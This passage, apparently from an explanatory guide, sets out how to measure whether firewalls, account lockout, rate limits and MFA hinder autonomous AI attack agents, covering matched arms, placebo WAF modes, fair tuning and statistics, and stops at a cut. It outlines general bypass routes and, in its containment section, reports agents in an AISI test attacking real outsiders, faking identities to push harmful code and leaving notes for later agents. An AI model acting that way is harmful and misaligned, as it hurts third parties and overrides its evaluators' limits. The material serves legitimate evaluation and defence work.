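# Testing AI attackers with perimeter defences switched on and off

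## Why test an AI attacker with the defences both on and off?

An AI attacker, or agent, is a large language model with tools and a goal that plans and carries out a cyber-attack without a human directing each step. AI developers, security companies and government institutes run these agents against practice targets to learn how capable the underlying models are. A perimeter defence is a control that stands between an outsider and a system. Many practice targets have none, but real systems usually do. Four common ones are web application firewalls, account lockout, rate limiting and multi-factor authentication. The most direct way to learn how much each control hinders an AI attacker is to run the same agent against identical targets, with the control on in one set of runs and off in the other.

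### What an agent does in a run

A run is one attempt by the agent on one target, from a clean start until the agent succeeds, stops trying or reaches the budget limit. A program around the model, usually called a harness or scaffold, gives it the goal. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it on an attack machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. Against a website, the agent might fetch the front page, list the links and forms, guess the addresses of unlinked pages, try odd inputs on whatever it finds, and build an attack on the first input that causes unexpected behaviour.

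*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) describes a fairly typical set of conditions. The six agents had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack software, and in the hardest setting they started a web task with only the target application's address. An agent had 150 steps for a web application or 500 for an internal network, and two hours for either. Most of the agents worked mainly with Python scripts and curl, a command that sends web requests. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, found on average 16.1% of the suite's 110 web vulnerabilities per attempt and spent about 28 minutes on each application.

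Testers score such runs in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the designers hide a string of text, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it. The agent usually scores 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else, so an agent that completes every step except the last gets nothing. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found that only four of 19 benchmarks give partial credit.

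Scores on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence tests, tend to measure progress by counting steps completed or machines taken over. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a range named "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

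### How the four defences act on an attacker

A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of an application and blocks web requests that match attack rules or score as suspicious, so those requests never reach the application. Suppose a search box has an SQL injection flaw, which lets text typed into the box run as a database command. An attacker who submits a stock attack string gets an error page from the WAF instead of the contents of the database. But the flaw is still there, and the attacker can send the same command in a different form, such as in another encoding or with a comment in the middle of a keyword. Each retry uses up a step and may leave a line in the log. Some attacks contain nothing for the filter to match. For example, if changing the invoice number in a web address from 1041 to 1042 brings up another customer's invoice, that request looks like any other. Stricter rules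 catch more of the rewritten attacks but also produce more false positives, which are legitimate requests or logins that a defence blocks or flags.

Account lockout counters password guessing by blocking logins to an account after a set number of failed attempts. If five failures lock an account for 15 minutes, an attacker gets at most 20 guesses an hour, or 480 a day, and trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about three weeks. Failures are normally counted per account, so lockout misses password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on each of a thousand accounts and no single account reaches the limit. Lockout also does nothing against someone who already has the right password, and it lets any outsider lock real users out by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

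A rate limit caps the number of requests that a system accepts from one source or account in a given time. It applies regardless of what the requests contain, so it restricts anything an attacker does in bulk. At 60 requests a minute, trying 30,000 possible page addresses takes more than eight hours, and only 7,200 requests would get through within the two-hour limit that Liu and colleagues set. An agent that chooses each request carefully and sends one at a time might never reach the cap. In their web tests, GPT-5.5 was the only model that visibly used a bulk address-guessing tool, so a rate limit could conceivably hinder the strongest agent more than the weaker ones. An attacker with many source addresses can spread requests across them, unless the cap applies to the account.

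Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or the touch of a hardware key, so a guessed or stolen password is not enough to open the account. An attacker might get the second proof through a fake login page that relays the victim's code to the real one. Hardware keys and passkeys resist this because they work only with the genuine site's address. An attacker can also bypass MFA by stealing the token that a browser keeps after a successful login, or by finding an old service account that never had MFA. MFA does not protect against a software flaw that anyone can reach without logging in.

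These controls can either close an attack path or add friction. A defence closes a path when the attack no longer works, and adds friction when the attack still works but takes more time or money or makes more noise. Requiring MFA with hardware keys on every login closes the path from a stolen password to an account. Lockout mostly adds friction to password guessing. The value of friction depends on how much it costs the attacker to keep trying, and for AI attackers that cost can be low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a range run of 100 million tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much less capable attacker on the same range. A control that made the DeepSeek run ten times longer would raise its cost to about $12.

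Friction and closed paths can look alike in an experiment, because every run eventually stops. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defender agents. These defenders harden machines and respond to intrusions, so they are not perimeter defences. On two of the networks, the most effective defensive strategy cut the share of flags captured from 100% to 0%. On a separate enterprise scenario, the attacker advanced a third as fast and compromised 45% fewer machines. The enterprise result is plainly friction. The zeros look like closed paths, but heavy friction would also produce them, because sessions on those two networks stopped after 60 minutes.

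### What an undefended score leaves open

From its April 2026 results, AISI could not say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The test ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described its test networks as small and undefended, with initial access already gained. AISI repeated the point about missing defences in July.

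The phrase about initial access matters most for perimeter defences. An attack that begins inside the network has already passed the point where a WAF or an MFA prompt at the edge would be, so even a high score doesn't measure those controls at all.

Even when agents start outside the perimeter, very different attackers can get the same score with the defences off. Two agents might each break into an undefended web application in 60% of runs, one finding the flaw with a dozen well-chosen requests and the other with 40,000. A rate limit might stop the second but would barely affect the first.

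It is also unclear how an agent's behaviour on an undefended target carries over to a defended one. Liu and colleagues put honeypots (decoy systems that no legitimate user has reason to touch) and host defences into some of their ranges. Agents repeatedly tripped the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which suggests that defences would catch a good deal. But in the same tests, when anti-virus software deleted a malicious file, agents altered the file and quickly recovered their foothold. Runs without defences cannot show whether an agent would adapt like this, because nothing blocks it.

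Evaluators have known about the gap for some time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of CTF tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, reported that Anthropic's Claude Code agent solved all their CTF challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. They called for tests with active defenders, but warned that such tests are costly to build and depend on the defenders' skill. A perimeter defence is easier to test because it consists mostly of settings, which the experimenter can restore before each run.

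Adding defences to the target is necessary, but it doesn't by itself show how much each defence hinders the attacker. AISI has since built a hardened range, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. But the range's protections were tested together, so the results don't separate their effects.

### The on/off experiment

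An ablation experiment removes or adds one component, keeps the rest fixed and measures the difference. Machine-learning researchers use ablations to find out which part of a system is responsible for a result. Here the component is a defence. The runs with the defence on form the defended arm, and the matching runs with it off form the undefended arm. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) applies this design to a related problem, the security of applications built on language models. The same testing agents run against four small servers that differ in their defences, and the first server has none.

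In a hypothetical test, an agent attacks a web shop 100 times with the WAF off and succeeds 60 times. It then attacks an identical copy 100 times with the WAF on and succeeds 30 times. The WAF has cut the agent's success rate by 30 percentage points, or by half.

Neither arm would have been enough alone. With only the defended result, a reader could credit the WAF with all 70 failures, when about 40 would have happened anyway. Agents fail for many reasons besides defences. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the main reason on web applications was poor exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the entry page and 11% of those six away. Chance also affects the results. The same model found 31 vulnerabilities in at least one of three attempts but only 17 in two or more, so a single run per arm would prove very little.

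Cost is the second outcome to compare, after success. Suppose that a run against the web shop costs $10 undefended and $14 defended, because the agent takes extra steps to rewrite blocked requests. The cost per success is the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It comes to about $17 with the WAF off ($1,000 over 60 successes) and about $47, nearly three times as much, with it on ($1,400 over 30).

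The third outcome is stealth, meaning how little an attack shows up in the defender's logs and alerts. If 25 of the 30 successful runs with defences on set off a WAF alert before the break-in, a defender who watches the alerts has a chance to stop most of them. Stealth needs to be measured separately because it does not necessarily rise with success. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular scored that model at 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%.

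An experiment of this kind measures how much one control, in one configuration, hinders one agent on one target. It does not give the likelihood that a real organisation will suffer a breach. Real attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, three tries at the invented shop would succeed at least once about 94% of the time with the WAF off and 66% with it on, so a defence that halves success per run cuts the chance of an eventual break-in by less than a third. An alert defender might block the attacker after the first try, which would make the WAF far more useful than the per-run figure suggests. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI on further barriers outside a controlled test, including getting initial access and outpacing a security team that responds. Attackers may also get in by another route. If a shop's supplier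 has a remote login with a stolen password, the WAF on the shop's website does nothing to stop an attacker from using it.

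## How do you make sure that only the defence differs?

In the invented web-shop test, success fell from 60 runs in 100 to 30 when the WAF was on. The whole drop can be attributed to the WAF only if the two arms were otherwise the same. Ordinary differences between arms can change the success rate as much as a defence does. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source hacking agents on 70 web targets with known flaws. When one agent used GPT-5 instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the share of flaws it exploited fell from 77.1% to 64.3%. Another agent's share rose from 61.4% to 81.4% after the researchers gave it a collection of verified attack templates. If the defended and undefended arms of a test differed in either of these ways, the tester could report an effect of about 13 or 20 points for a defence that did nothing.

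### The same agent in both arms

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can affect an AI system's test result: the model, its system instructions, the user's prompt, skill guidance, the available tools and the target environment. The department's testbed, Stormbreaker, lets users vary such components and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. In an on/off test of a perimeter defence, everything on that list stays fixed except one setting in the target environment.

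Both arms should use the same dated version of the model, because a general product name can point to a different model next week. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, must also match. So must the provider's misuse filters, which interrupt a model that appears to be helping with a cyber-attack. Even with identical settings, these filters may interrupt the agent more often in the defended arm, because an agent that faces a WAF writes more code to evade detection. The tester could then mistake the filters' effect for the WAF's, so the harness should log every interruption.

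The agent's step budget can also differ between defended and undefended tasks. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts WAFs in front of some of its vulnerable web applications. Agents had at most 80 steps for a task with a single undefended flaw, but 150 for every other kind of task, including those with a WAF. The larger allowance is sensible for harder work, but it means that the difference between the scores can't be attributed to the WAF alone.

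Giving both arms the same budget can still bias the result, depending on whether the budget caps steps or time. Suppose an account lockout lasts 15 minutes. Under a step cap, the lockout uses almost none of the budget, since the agent can wait it out with a single command. Under a two-hour time cap, each lockout uses up an eighth of the run. A tester can apply both caps to both arms, set them well above what a typical successful run needs, and record which cap, if any, ended each run.

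### Identical targets, fresh for every run

Both arms should start from the same saved image of the target, with the same software, accounts and planted flaw. Inspect Cyber, a toolkit for building cyber evaluations, supports this with "variants" of an evaluation, which inherit every setting that the designer does not override. Its *Evaluation Configuration* suggests using variants to add protections to a vulnerable service, among other uses. The designer writes the target once and the defended variant contains only the change, which leaves little room for accidental differences.

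The flag should change from run to run. Liu and colleagues generated a new flag for each PACEbench target, so an agent couldn't score by inventing or repeating one.

Software versions need to be pinned because they can change without any action by the tester. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* describes a WAF container that starts with the latest stable release of the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of attack-detection rules. Two testers who start the container a month apart may therefore get different rules, unless they name an exact release, such as v4.25.0. Versions on the attack machine also need to be pinned, because an agent that downloads its tools during a run may get newer ones in later runs.

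An agent can also leave behind something the next one can use, such as a web shell, a small program that gives it control of the server. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues destroyed and rebuilt the target's container before every run. When perimeter defences are on, they need resetting too. A lockout counter left at four failures out of five, or a rate limiter that still counts the previous agent's requests, makes the next run harder than it should be. Simultaneous runs need separate source addresses, or their requests will count towards the same limits.

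The order of runs matters as well. Suppose a tester completes 100 undefended runs on Monday and 100 defended runs on Friday. On Wednesday the model's provider tightens a filter, and a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded now end in refusal. The success rate would fall from 60% to 54% even if the WAF blocked nothing, and the tester would credit those six points to the WAF. The tester can prevent this by interleaving the arms, which means running them in small blocks, say one run of each, and picking the order within each block at random. Any change at the provider then affects both arms about equally. If something stops the experiment halfway, the tester still has two comparable half-sized arms.

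### The placebo arm

A WAF could affect an agent without blocking any of its attacks. It often works as a proxy, a separate server that receives each request, inspects it and passes it on to the application. This adds a delay and can change the headers, the lines of metadata sent with requests and responses. The WAF might also break a page.

*Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (Brandner, 2026) measured the delay a WAF adds, in a test at ETH Zürich. ModSecurity, an open-source WAF engine, ran the roughly 700 rules of the Core Rule Set in front of a simple web service. It added an average of 4.6 milliseconds to each request, which made the service more than six times slower. Duplicating every rule raised the delay to 10.2 milliseconds.

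The sixfold slowdown would matter less in most attacks, because the service in the experiment only echoed requests back, which must have taken less than a millisecond. On a page that takes 200 milliseconds to load, an extra 4.6 milliseconds is about 2%, and an agent that sent 10,000 requests one after another would lose 46 seconds. So latency alone will rarely change the outcome of a run, though it could spoil an attack that relies on tiny differences in response time, for example to tell real usernames from invented ones. The effects of altered headers and broken pages are harder to predict.

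A placebo arm isolates the effect of blocking. The WAF stays in the traffic path and inspects and logs every request, but blocks nothing. In ModSecurity this setting is "DetectionOnly". Cassar, on the blog of the web-security vendor Peakhour, lists the equivalents as Detection mode in Azure, Count in AWS and preview in Google Cloud Armor. AWS's *Testing and tuning* warns customers that switching a rule to count mode lets in the attacks that the rule used to stop, but a placebo arm should let them in. In the CRS container, a single variable sets the mode, so the placebo and defended arms can differ by one word in one file.

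Suppose an AI attacker succeeds against the web shop 60% of the time with no WAF, 58% with the placebo and 30% with blocking on. Blocking then accounts for 28 points of the drop and the WAF's mere presence for two, which may well be chance. If the success rate with the placebo were 45% instead, half of the drop would have nothing to do with blocking, and the tester should look for a fault, such as a form that no longer works through the proxy.

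The placebo's log also shows which requests the WAF would have blocked, but estimating the defended success rate from that log alone misses how agents adapt, because an agent that is never blocked has no reason to rewrite its attack. Suppose 60 of 100 placebo runs succeed, and 50 of those depended on a request that the WAF would have stopped. The estimated defended success rate would be 10%. If the actual rate in the blocking arm is 30%, the other 20 points probably come from agents changing their attacks after being blocked.

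Log-only mode does not perfectly match blocking mode. ModSecurity's recommended configuration file rejects any request body larger than about 13 megabytes, but in DetectionOnly mode the software processes part of the oversized body instead. If an agent hid an attack behind enough padding to exceed that limit, the request would be rejected in the defended arm but might get through in the placebo arm without leaving an alert. This difference seems tolerable as long as the tester checks for such requests.

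Other controls can have placebos too. A login service can count failed attempts and log when it would have locked an account, without locking it. A rate limiter can record excess requests and let them pass. For MFA, the closest equivalent is a login that asks for a code and accepts any. This removes the protection but keeps the extra page, which might confuse an agent.

Two checks before each run catch most set-up errors. The OWASP CRS documentation suggests sending a harmless request that looks malicious because it contains the path of a password file. The blocking arm should return error 403 ("forbidden"), and both WAF arms should log the request. The tester should also confirm that the application can be reached only through the WAF. On a small container network, the attack machine can sometimes reach the application's address directly, and an agent that scans the network will find it.

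### Can anyone solve the defended target?

A success rate of zero in the defended arm is hard to interpret unless someone has shown that success was possible. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* calls solvability the most important check before an evaluation. The designer writes a script that carries out the correct attack on the target, then passes the result through the normal scoring. Any score below perfect points to a fault in the set-up. The page cites a change in Kali Linux that made many evaluations impossible to solve. Without the check, testers would have recorded the resulting failures as limits of the agent. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, an implementation of a well-known set of CTF challenges, includes solution scripts for the same purpose.

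In an on/off experiment, the script has to run in every arm. If the standard attack works unchanged both with and without the defence, the defence doesn't cover that attack, and the measured effect will be close to zero however good the agent is. The most informative target is one where the standard attack fails with the defence on but a reworked version succeeds, because a skilled agent then has something to find.

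Sometimes a defence closes the only path into a target, so no attack can succeed. Suppose the only way in is a stolen password, and the defended arm requires a hardware key at every login. Every agent will score zero, however capable it is. This shows that multi-factor authentication (MFA) blocks that path, but the tester could have established that without running any agents. To learn something about the agents, the designer has to provide another way in, such as an old service account that never had MFA. The size of the measured effect then depends on how well the designer hid that account, so a report of the experiment should list every known route into the target and which controls cover it.

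In PACEbench, for example, the three WAF tasks used the latest stable versions of widely used open-source products with no publicly known vulnerabilities, so an agent had to discover a new bypass. None of the seven models found one. Liu and colleagues do not describe a working solution, so the zeros could mean that the agents were weak or that the tasks were impossible. A task with no known solution can still serve as a warning, because any success on it would be important news, but it can't measure how much a WAF reduces success.

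A scripted solution does not test the prompt. Inspect Cyber's check runs no model, so the script would still pass if the instructions were wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents in a number of runs received misconfigured instructions, which made it appear that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Having a person or a model solve the task from the written prompt alone would catch such errors.

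### What to tell the agent

If the prompt mentions a WAF only in the defended arm, the tester has changed both the defence and what the agent knows about it. The simplest remedy is to use the same prompt in both arms, which can either leave out defences or state that the target may have some. Leaving them out is closer to the position of a real outsider, who gets no briefing but can often infer a WAF from the first 403 page. To measure the effect of warning the agent about a WAF, the tester can run four arms, with the defence on or off and the warning included or left out.

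An agent can behave differently once it notices a defence, even if the defence would not have stopped it. A model that willingly attacks an obvious practice target may refuse when the task requires evading a security product, because the target looks more like a real victim. It may also conclude too early that the task is hopeless. The agents in PACEbench could end a run by declaring that they were done, and many harnesses allow something similar.

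Suppose that 30 of 100 defended runs succeed, and that in another 15 the agent quits after its first blocked request. The success rate among the other 85 runs is about 35%. If the agent had carried on in the 15 abandoned runs and done equally well, the total would have been about 35 successes. Roughly five points of the WAF's apparent effect would then come from the agent's lack of persistence, which a human operator could fix by restarting it. The tester should therefore log whether each run ended in success, the agent giving up, a refusal, a block by the provider's filter or an exhausted budget. Discarding the refusals would bias the comparison, because they are probably more common in one arm.

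Telling agents to persist makes them less likely to give up early. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the system prompt from the July test at AISI, which told agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to try other methods and tools. A test should include the same instruction in both arms or omit it from both.

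Testers also have to decide whether to tell the agent where the flaw is. Without the attack templates, the agents in the 70-target tests by Yu and colleagues identified the right vulnerability only 46% to 61% of the time. When an agent doesn't find the flaw, there is no exploit for the WAF to block, and the run fails whether the WAF is on or off. Yu and colleagues named the vulnerability whenever an agent had missed it, which let them measure exploitation separately. An on/off test could do the same in both arms, so that more of the runs reach the WAF. The result would be narrower, because a WAF can also disrupt the search for flaws, and the test would no longer measure that effect.

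### Adding, removing and combining controls

With four controls to test, there are three standard designs. A cell here is one combination of controls, with its own set of runs.

| Design | Cells for four controls | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One control added | 5 (none, and each control alone) | What would this control do for a system that has none? |
| One control removed | 5 (all four, and all but one) | What would a fully protected system lose without it? |
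| Full factorial | 16 (every combination) | How does each control work with each mix of the others? |

A control's measured effect can differ greatly depending on whether you add it alone or remove it from a set. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 60% of runs with no controls on, 40% with either one of two controls on, and 38% with both. Adding either control alone lowers success by 20 points, but removing either from the pair raises it by only 2. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the controls are largely redundant: they stop mostly the same attacks. For example, a WAF and a rate limit might both stop an agent that floods the site with a noisy scanner, and both might miss one that sends a few careful requests. If the controls had stopped entirely different attacks, success with both on would have been 20%.

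A company that sells one of these controls would quote the 20 points, and a finance department that wants to cancel it could quote the 2. If someone needs a single figure, the average is a fair choice, because it gives each control 11 points, which add up to the full drop of 22.

Adding controls one at a time can also make them look less useful than they are. Account lockout alone pushes an agent towards password spraying. A rate limit alone may stop the spraying but leave slow guessing on one account. With both on, neither method works well. The agent's success rate might be 60% with neither control, 55% with either one and 20% with both. Adding either control alone would then lower the rate by only 5 percentage points, which could lead an organisation to buy neither. Removing either one from the pair would raise it by 35 points.

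Only a full factorial design shows every such interaction. With four controls that are each on or off, it needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. It uses runs efficiently because every run provides information about every control. With 800 runs, each cell gets 50, and each control is on in 400 runs and off in 400. Dividing the same 800 runs among the five cells of the one-added design would leave 160 runs on each side of a comparison.

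The full design grows quickly if the controls have more than two settings. Four controls that can each be off, default or tuned give 81 cells. For on/off settings, a smaller design uses ten cells: no controls, each control alone, each combination of three, and all four. This measures how much each control adds when it is the only one on, and how much is lost when it is the only one off. A large gap between the two suggests that the control interacts with others, but doesn't show which pair is responsible.

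Testing a control is pointless on a target where it has nothing to block, such as account lockout on a site without a login, so the targets have to include attack paths that each control could plausibly block.

### Rules for fair tuning

A WAF's effect depends heavily on its settings, so whoever chooses them can more or less choose the result. The choices range from writing a rule that matches the planted flaw exactly to switching off a whole class of rules. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* shows that an administrator can exclude a single field on a single page from a single rule, or remove every SQL injection rule with one line.

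Testers should define "default configuration" when they report an experiment. The recommended ModSecurity file starts in DetectionOnly mode to avoid disrupting a live site, and so does the example container file in the CRS documentation. A tester who copies either file unchanged has installed a WAF that blocks nothing. In most experiments, the default configuration will therefore be the shipped rules with blocking switched on.

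The main setting in the Core Rule Set is the paranoia level, which runs from 1 to 4. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes level 1 as baseline protection that hardly ever raises a false alarm. Level 2 suits a site with real user data, level 3 suits online banking, and level 4 catches almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. Tuning away the false positives at level 4 can take many weeks. According to netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a new installation at higher levels produces thousands of false alarms. A separate anomaly threshold sets the score at which the WAF blocks a request, and *Paranoia Levels* recommends 5.

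Setting the level to 4 on a practice target takes a minute, and there are no customers to complain. The resulting WAF might stop nearly every agent, but no business could use it. So a tuned arm means little without a limit on the harm to legitimate users. Four rules would make it fair:

- **Who tunes.** Someone with real experience of the product, who has not seen the planted flaws or any agent's transcripts, and who has a fixed amount of time.
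- **On what traffic.** Legitimate use of the application, recorded or realistically simulated, including awkward inputs such as surnames with apostrophes and blog posts with HTML in them.
- **Frozen before the test.** The tuner hands over the final files before the first agent run, and nobody edits them afterwards.
- **A ceiling on false positives.** The configuration has to stay under a stated limit on fresh legitimate traffic that the tuner did not use.

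An example in the OWASP CRS tuning guide shows why the tuner must not know where the flaws are. At level 2, a WordPress author who puts a heading in a post triggers a rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. The usual fix exempts that field from that rule. If the planted flaw is in the same field, proper tuning removes the rule's protection from it. A tuner who knew about the flaw could avoid the exemption or add it on purpose, but a real administrator would not know about the flaw.

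A migration guide from OWASP CRS (2026) gives a procedure that experimenters can use. The administrator runs the WAF in detection mode, reviews which rules fired, adds narrow exclusions for the legitimate requests, confirms that the WAF still detects known attacks, and then turns on blocking. In an experiment, those known attacks should come from a public collection and not from the targets' own flaws. If a flaw is public and real administrators would write a special rule for it, that rule is a legitimate but different defence and should be tested in a separate arm.

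The ceiling should probably apply to visits as well as requests. Even with a limit of one wrongly blocked request in 1,000, about 5% of customers who make 50 requests each would hit a block if errors fell at random. The same reasoning applies to the login controls. A lockout after two failures is very effective against an agent guessing passwords, but it also locks out everyone who mistypes a password twice.

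### Keeping the agent inside the experiment

AISI's test in July 2026 compared two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

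The worst incident was one agent's attempt to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software. The agent created fake identities to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI says the attempts failed and its investigation found no real-world harm from them. Security staff noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

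AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools; they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do at full strength. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was most surprised by the lack of network restrictions and thought attacks on real targets were unsurprising under those conditions. AISI said this setup was common practice in frontier evaluations, but accepted that it had not revisited the risk quickly enough as models improved.

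This is a particular concern in on/off experiments because the defended arm makes the task harder on purpose. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions, although some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. If the defence closes the intended path, an agent with an open internet connection may look for another one outside the range, so this would presumably happen more often with the defence on.

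An agent reaching the public internet would also damage the data. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Rebuilding the target between runs can't remove material on someone else's website, so those runs were no longer independent of each other.

The safest arrangement is to block all outbound traffic by default and put the tools, software packages and manuals that an agent might need on a local server. However, a real attacker can search the web for recent ways around a particular WAF, and an agent that can't may look weaker, especially in the defended arm. A local copy of public bypass write-ups would partly make up for this. The outbound filter also has to be the same in every arm and stay off the path between agent and target, or it becomes another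 perimeter defence in the experiment.

AISI is adding real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the scope of an evaluation. The tester should decide before the first run how to score a run in which this happens. The simplest rule is to stop the run, count it as a failure in either arm, and report the number of stopped runs for each arm.

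## How are the effects on success, cost and stealth measured?

In the invented web-shop test, the WAF cut the agent's success rate from 60% to 30%. The risk difference (the undefended rate minus the defended rate) is 30 percentage points, and the risk ratio (the defended rate divided by the undefended rate) is 0.5. A weaker agent whose success rate falls from 10% to 5% gives the same ratio, but the WAF prevents only five break-ins per 100 attacks instead of 30. Someone deciding whether to buy the WAF probably wants the difference, while the ratio makes it easier to compare agents of different strengths. Readers can calculate either measure if a report gives both raw rates.

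### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the tester had stopped at ten runs per arm, with six successes undefended and three defended. The rates are still 60% and 30%, but chance could easily produce that gap. Fisher's exact test calculates how often the nine successes would split at least as unevenly as six and three if the WAF had no effect and the 20 results were divided at random into two groups of ten. The answer is 37% of the time (p = 0.37), and researchers usually call a result significant only when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 60-point cut in the agent's success rate to a 12-point increase. The test is therefore inconclusive, and the WAF may still have an effect. With 100 runs per arm and the same rates, the interval would be a cut of about 16 to 42 points.

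An experiment's power is the chance that it detects a real effect, and testers often aim for 80%. If the true success rates are 60% and 30%, the standard formula gives about 42 runs per arm. Fisher's test is more conservative and needs closer to 49. With ten runs per arm, the power is only about 12%, so if a WAF halved the agent's success rate, the tester would miss the effect in about seven experiments out of eight. Smaller effects need far more runs. Detecting a difference between 60% and 45% takes about 173 runs per arm. Detecting one between 60% and 50% takes nearly 390 per arm, which costs about $7,800 for both arms at $10 a run.

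An agent's true success rate may be above zero even if it never succeeds in the defended arm. An agent with a 10% success rate would still fail all of 30 runs about 4% of the time, so zero successes in 30 runs is compatible with a rate of up to roughly 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success. Anyone who claims that a control closes a path should report this limit.

Testers can also get false positives by checking the p-value as results come in and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05. With five evenly spaced checks, a useless defence would produce a "significant" difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation when its estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping for precision is much safer than stopping for significance, because it doesn't favour experiments in which one arm happens to be ahead.

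Measuring many outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. Four controls and three outcomes make 12 comparisons. If no control had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The tester should name one primary outcome before the first run and treat the rest as secondary.

### Comparing each target with itself

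If both arms use the same set of targets, the tester can compare each target with itself. Suppose an agent attacks 40 web applications once with the WAF off and once with it on:

| | Solved with WAF on | Not solved with WAF on |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with WAF off** | 18 | 10 |
| **Not solved with WAF off** | 2 | 10 |

The agent solved 28 targets (70%) undefended and 20 (50%) defended. It solved 18 targets in both arms and 10 in neither, and these don't show which arm is harder. Of the other 12, it solved ten only when they were undefended and two only when they were defended. If the WAF had no effect, each of these 12 would be equally likely to be solved only with it or only without it. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to two, which is 158 in 4,096 (p = 0.04).

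If the tester ignores the pairing and treats 28 out of 40 and 20 out of 40 as results from separate groups, a simple chi-square test gives p = 0.07 and Fisher's test gives p = 0.11. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because some applications are much harder than others, and comparing each target with itself removes those differences.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test on security agents, although it varied a hint rather than a defence. The researchers generated 92 versions of a multi-stage hacking task. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each version with a useful hint about network protocols, with a placebo message of the same length, and with no message. The primary outcome was whether the agent found a piece of information that it would need later. In 87 usable pairs, it did so 83 times with the hint and 57 times with the placebo. In 32 pairs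 only one of the two runs succeeded, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. Even a precisely measured effect can be specific to one model, however. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered the success count to 72 out of 91, against 90 with the placebo.

Seven of the 276 runs with the older model ended because the test software failed, and five of these were placebo runs. Shao and colleagues excluded the five incomplete pairs rather than rerunning the failed runs, then checked that their conclusion would hold whether all the missing runs had succeeded or all had failed. An on/off test needs the same check because the WAF can also crash, so more runs may be lost in the defended arm.

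The study also recorded how far each run got. In early tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. The task was meant to test whether the agent could reuse information, but in nine of the ten failures it never found the information. A tester who doesn't want to tell the agent where the flaw is could record which runs reach it and report those runs separately.

However, the success rate among runs that reach the flaw should not replace the overall result, because the defence may affect which runs reach it. Suppose a WAF blocks so much scanning that only the most skilful runs find the flawed page. These might succeed about as often as the average undefended run that finds it, and the WAF would look useless on this measure.

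Many runs on one target cannot make up for having few targets. A hundred runs per arm against one web shop measure the WAF's effect on that shop quite precisely, but the WAF's rules may happen to match that shop's flaw. Ten runs per arm on each of ten shops are better, although they do not count as 100 independent results. The tester can calculate the difference between arms for each shop and analyse the ten differences.

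### The trap of rerunning only the successes

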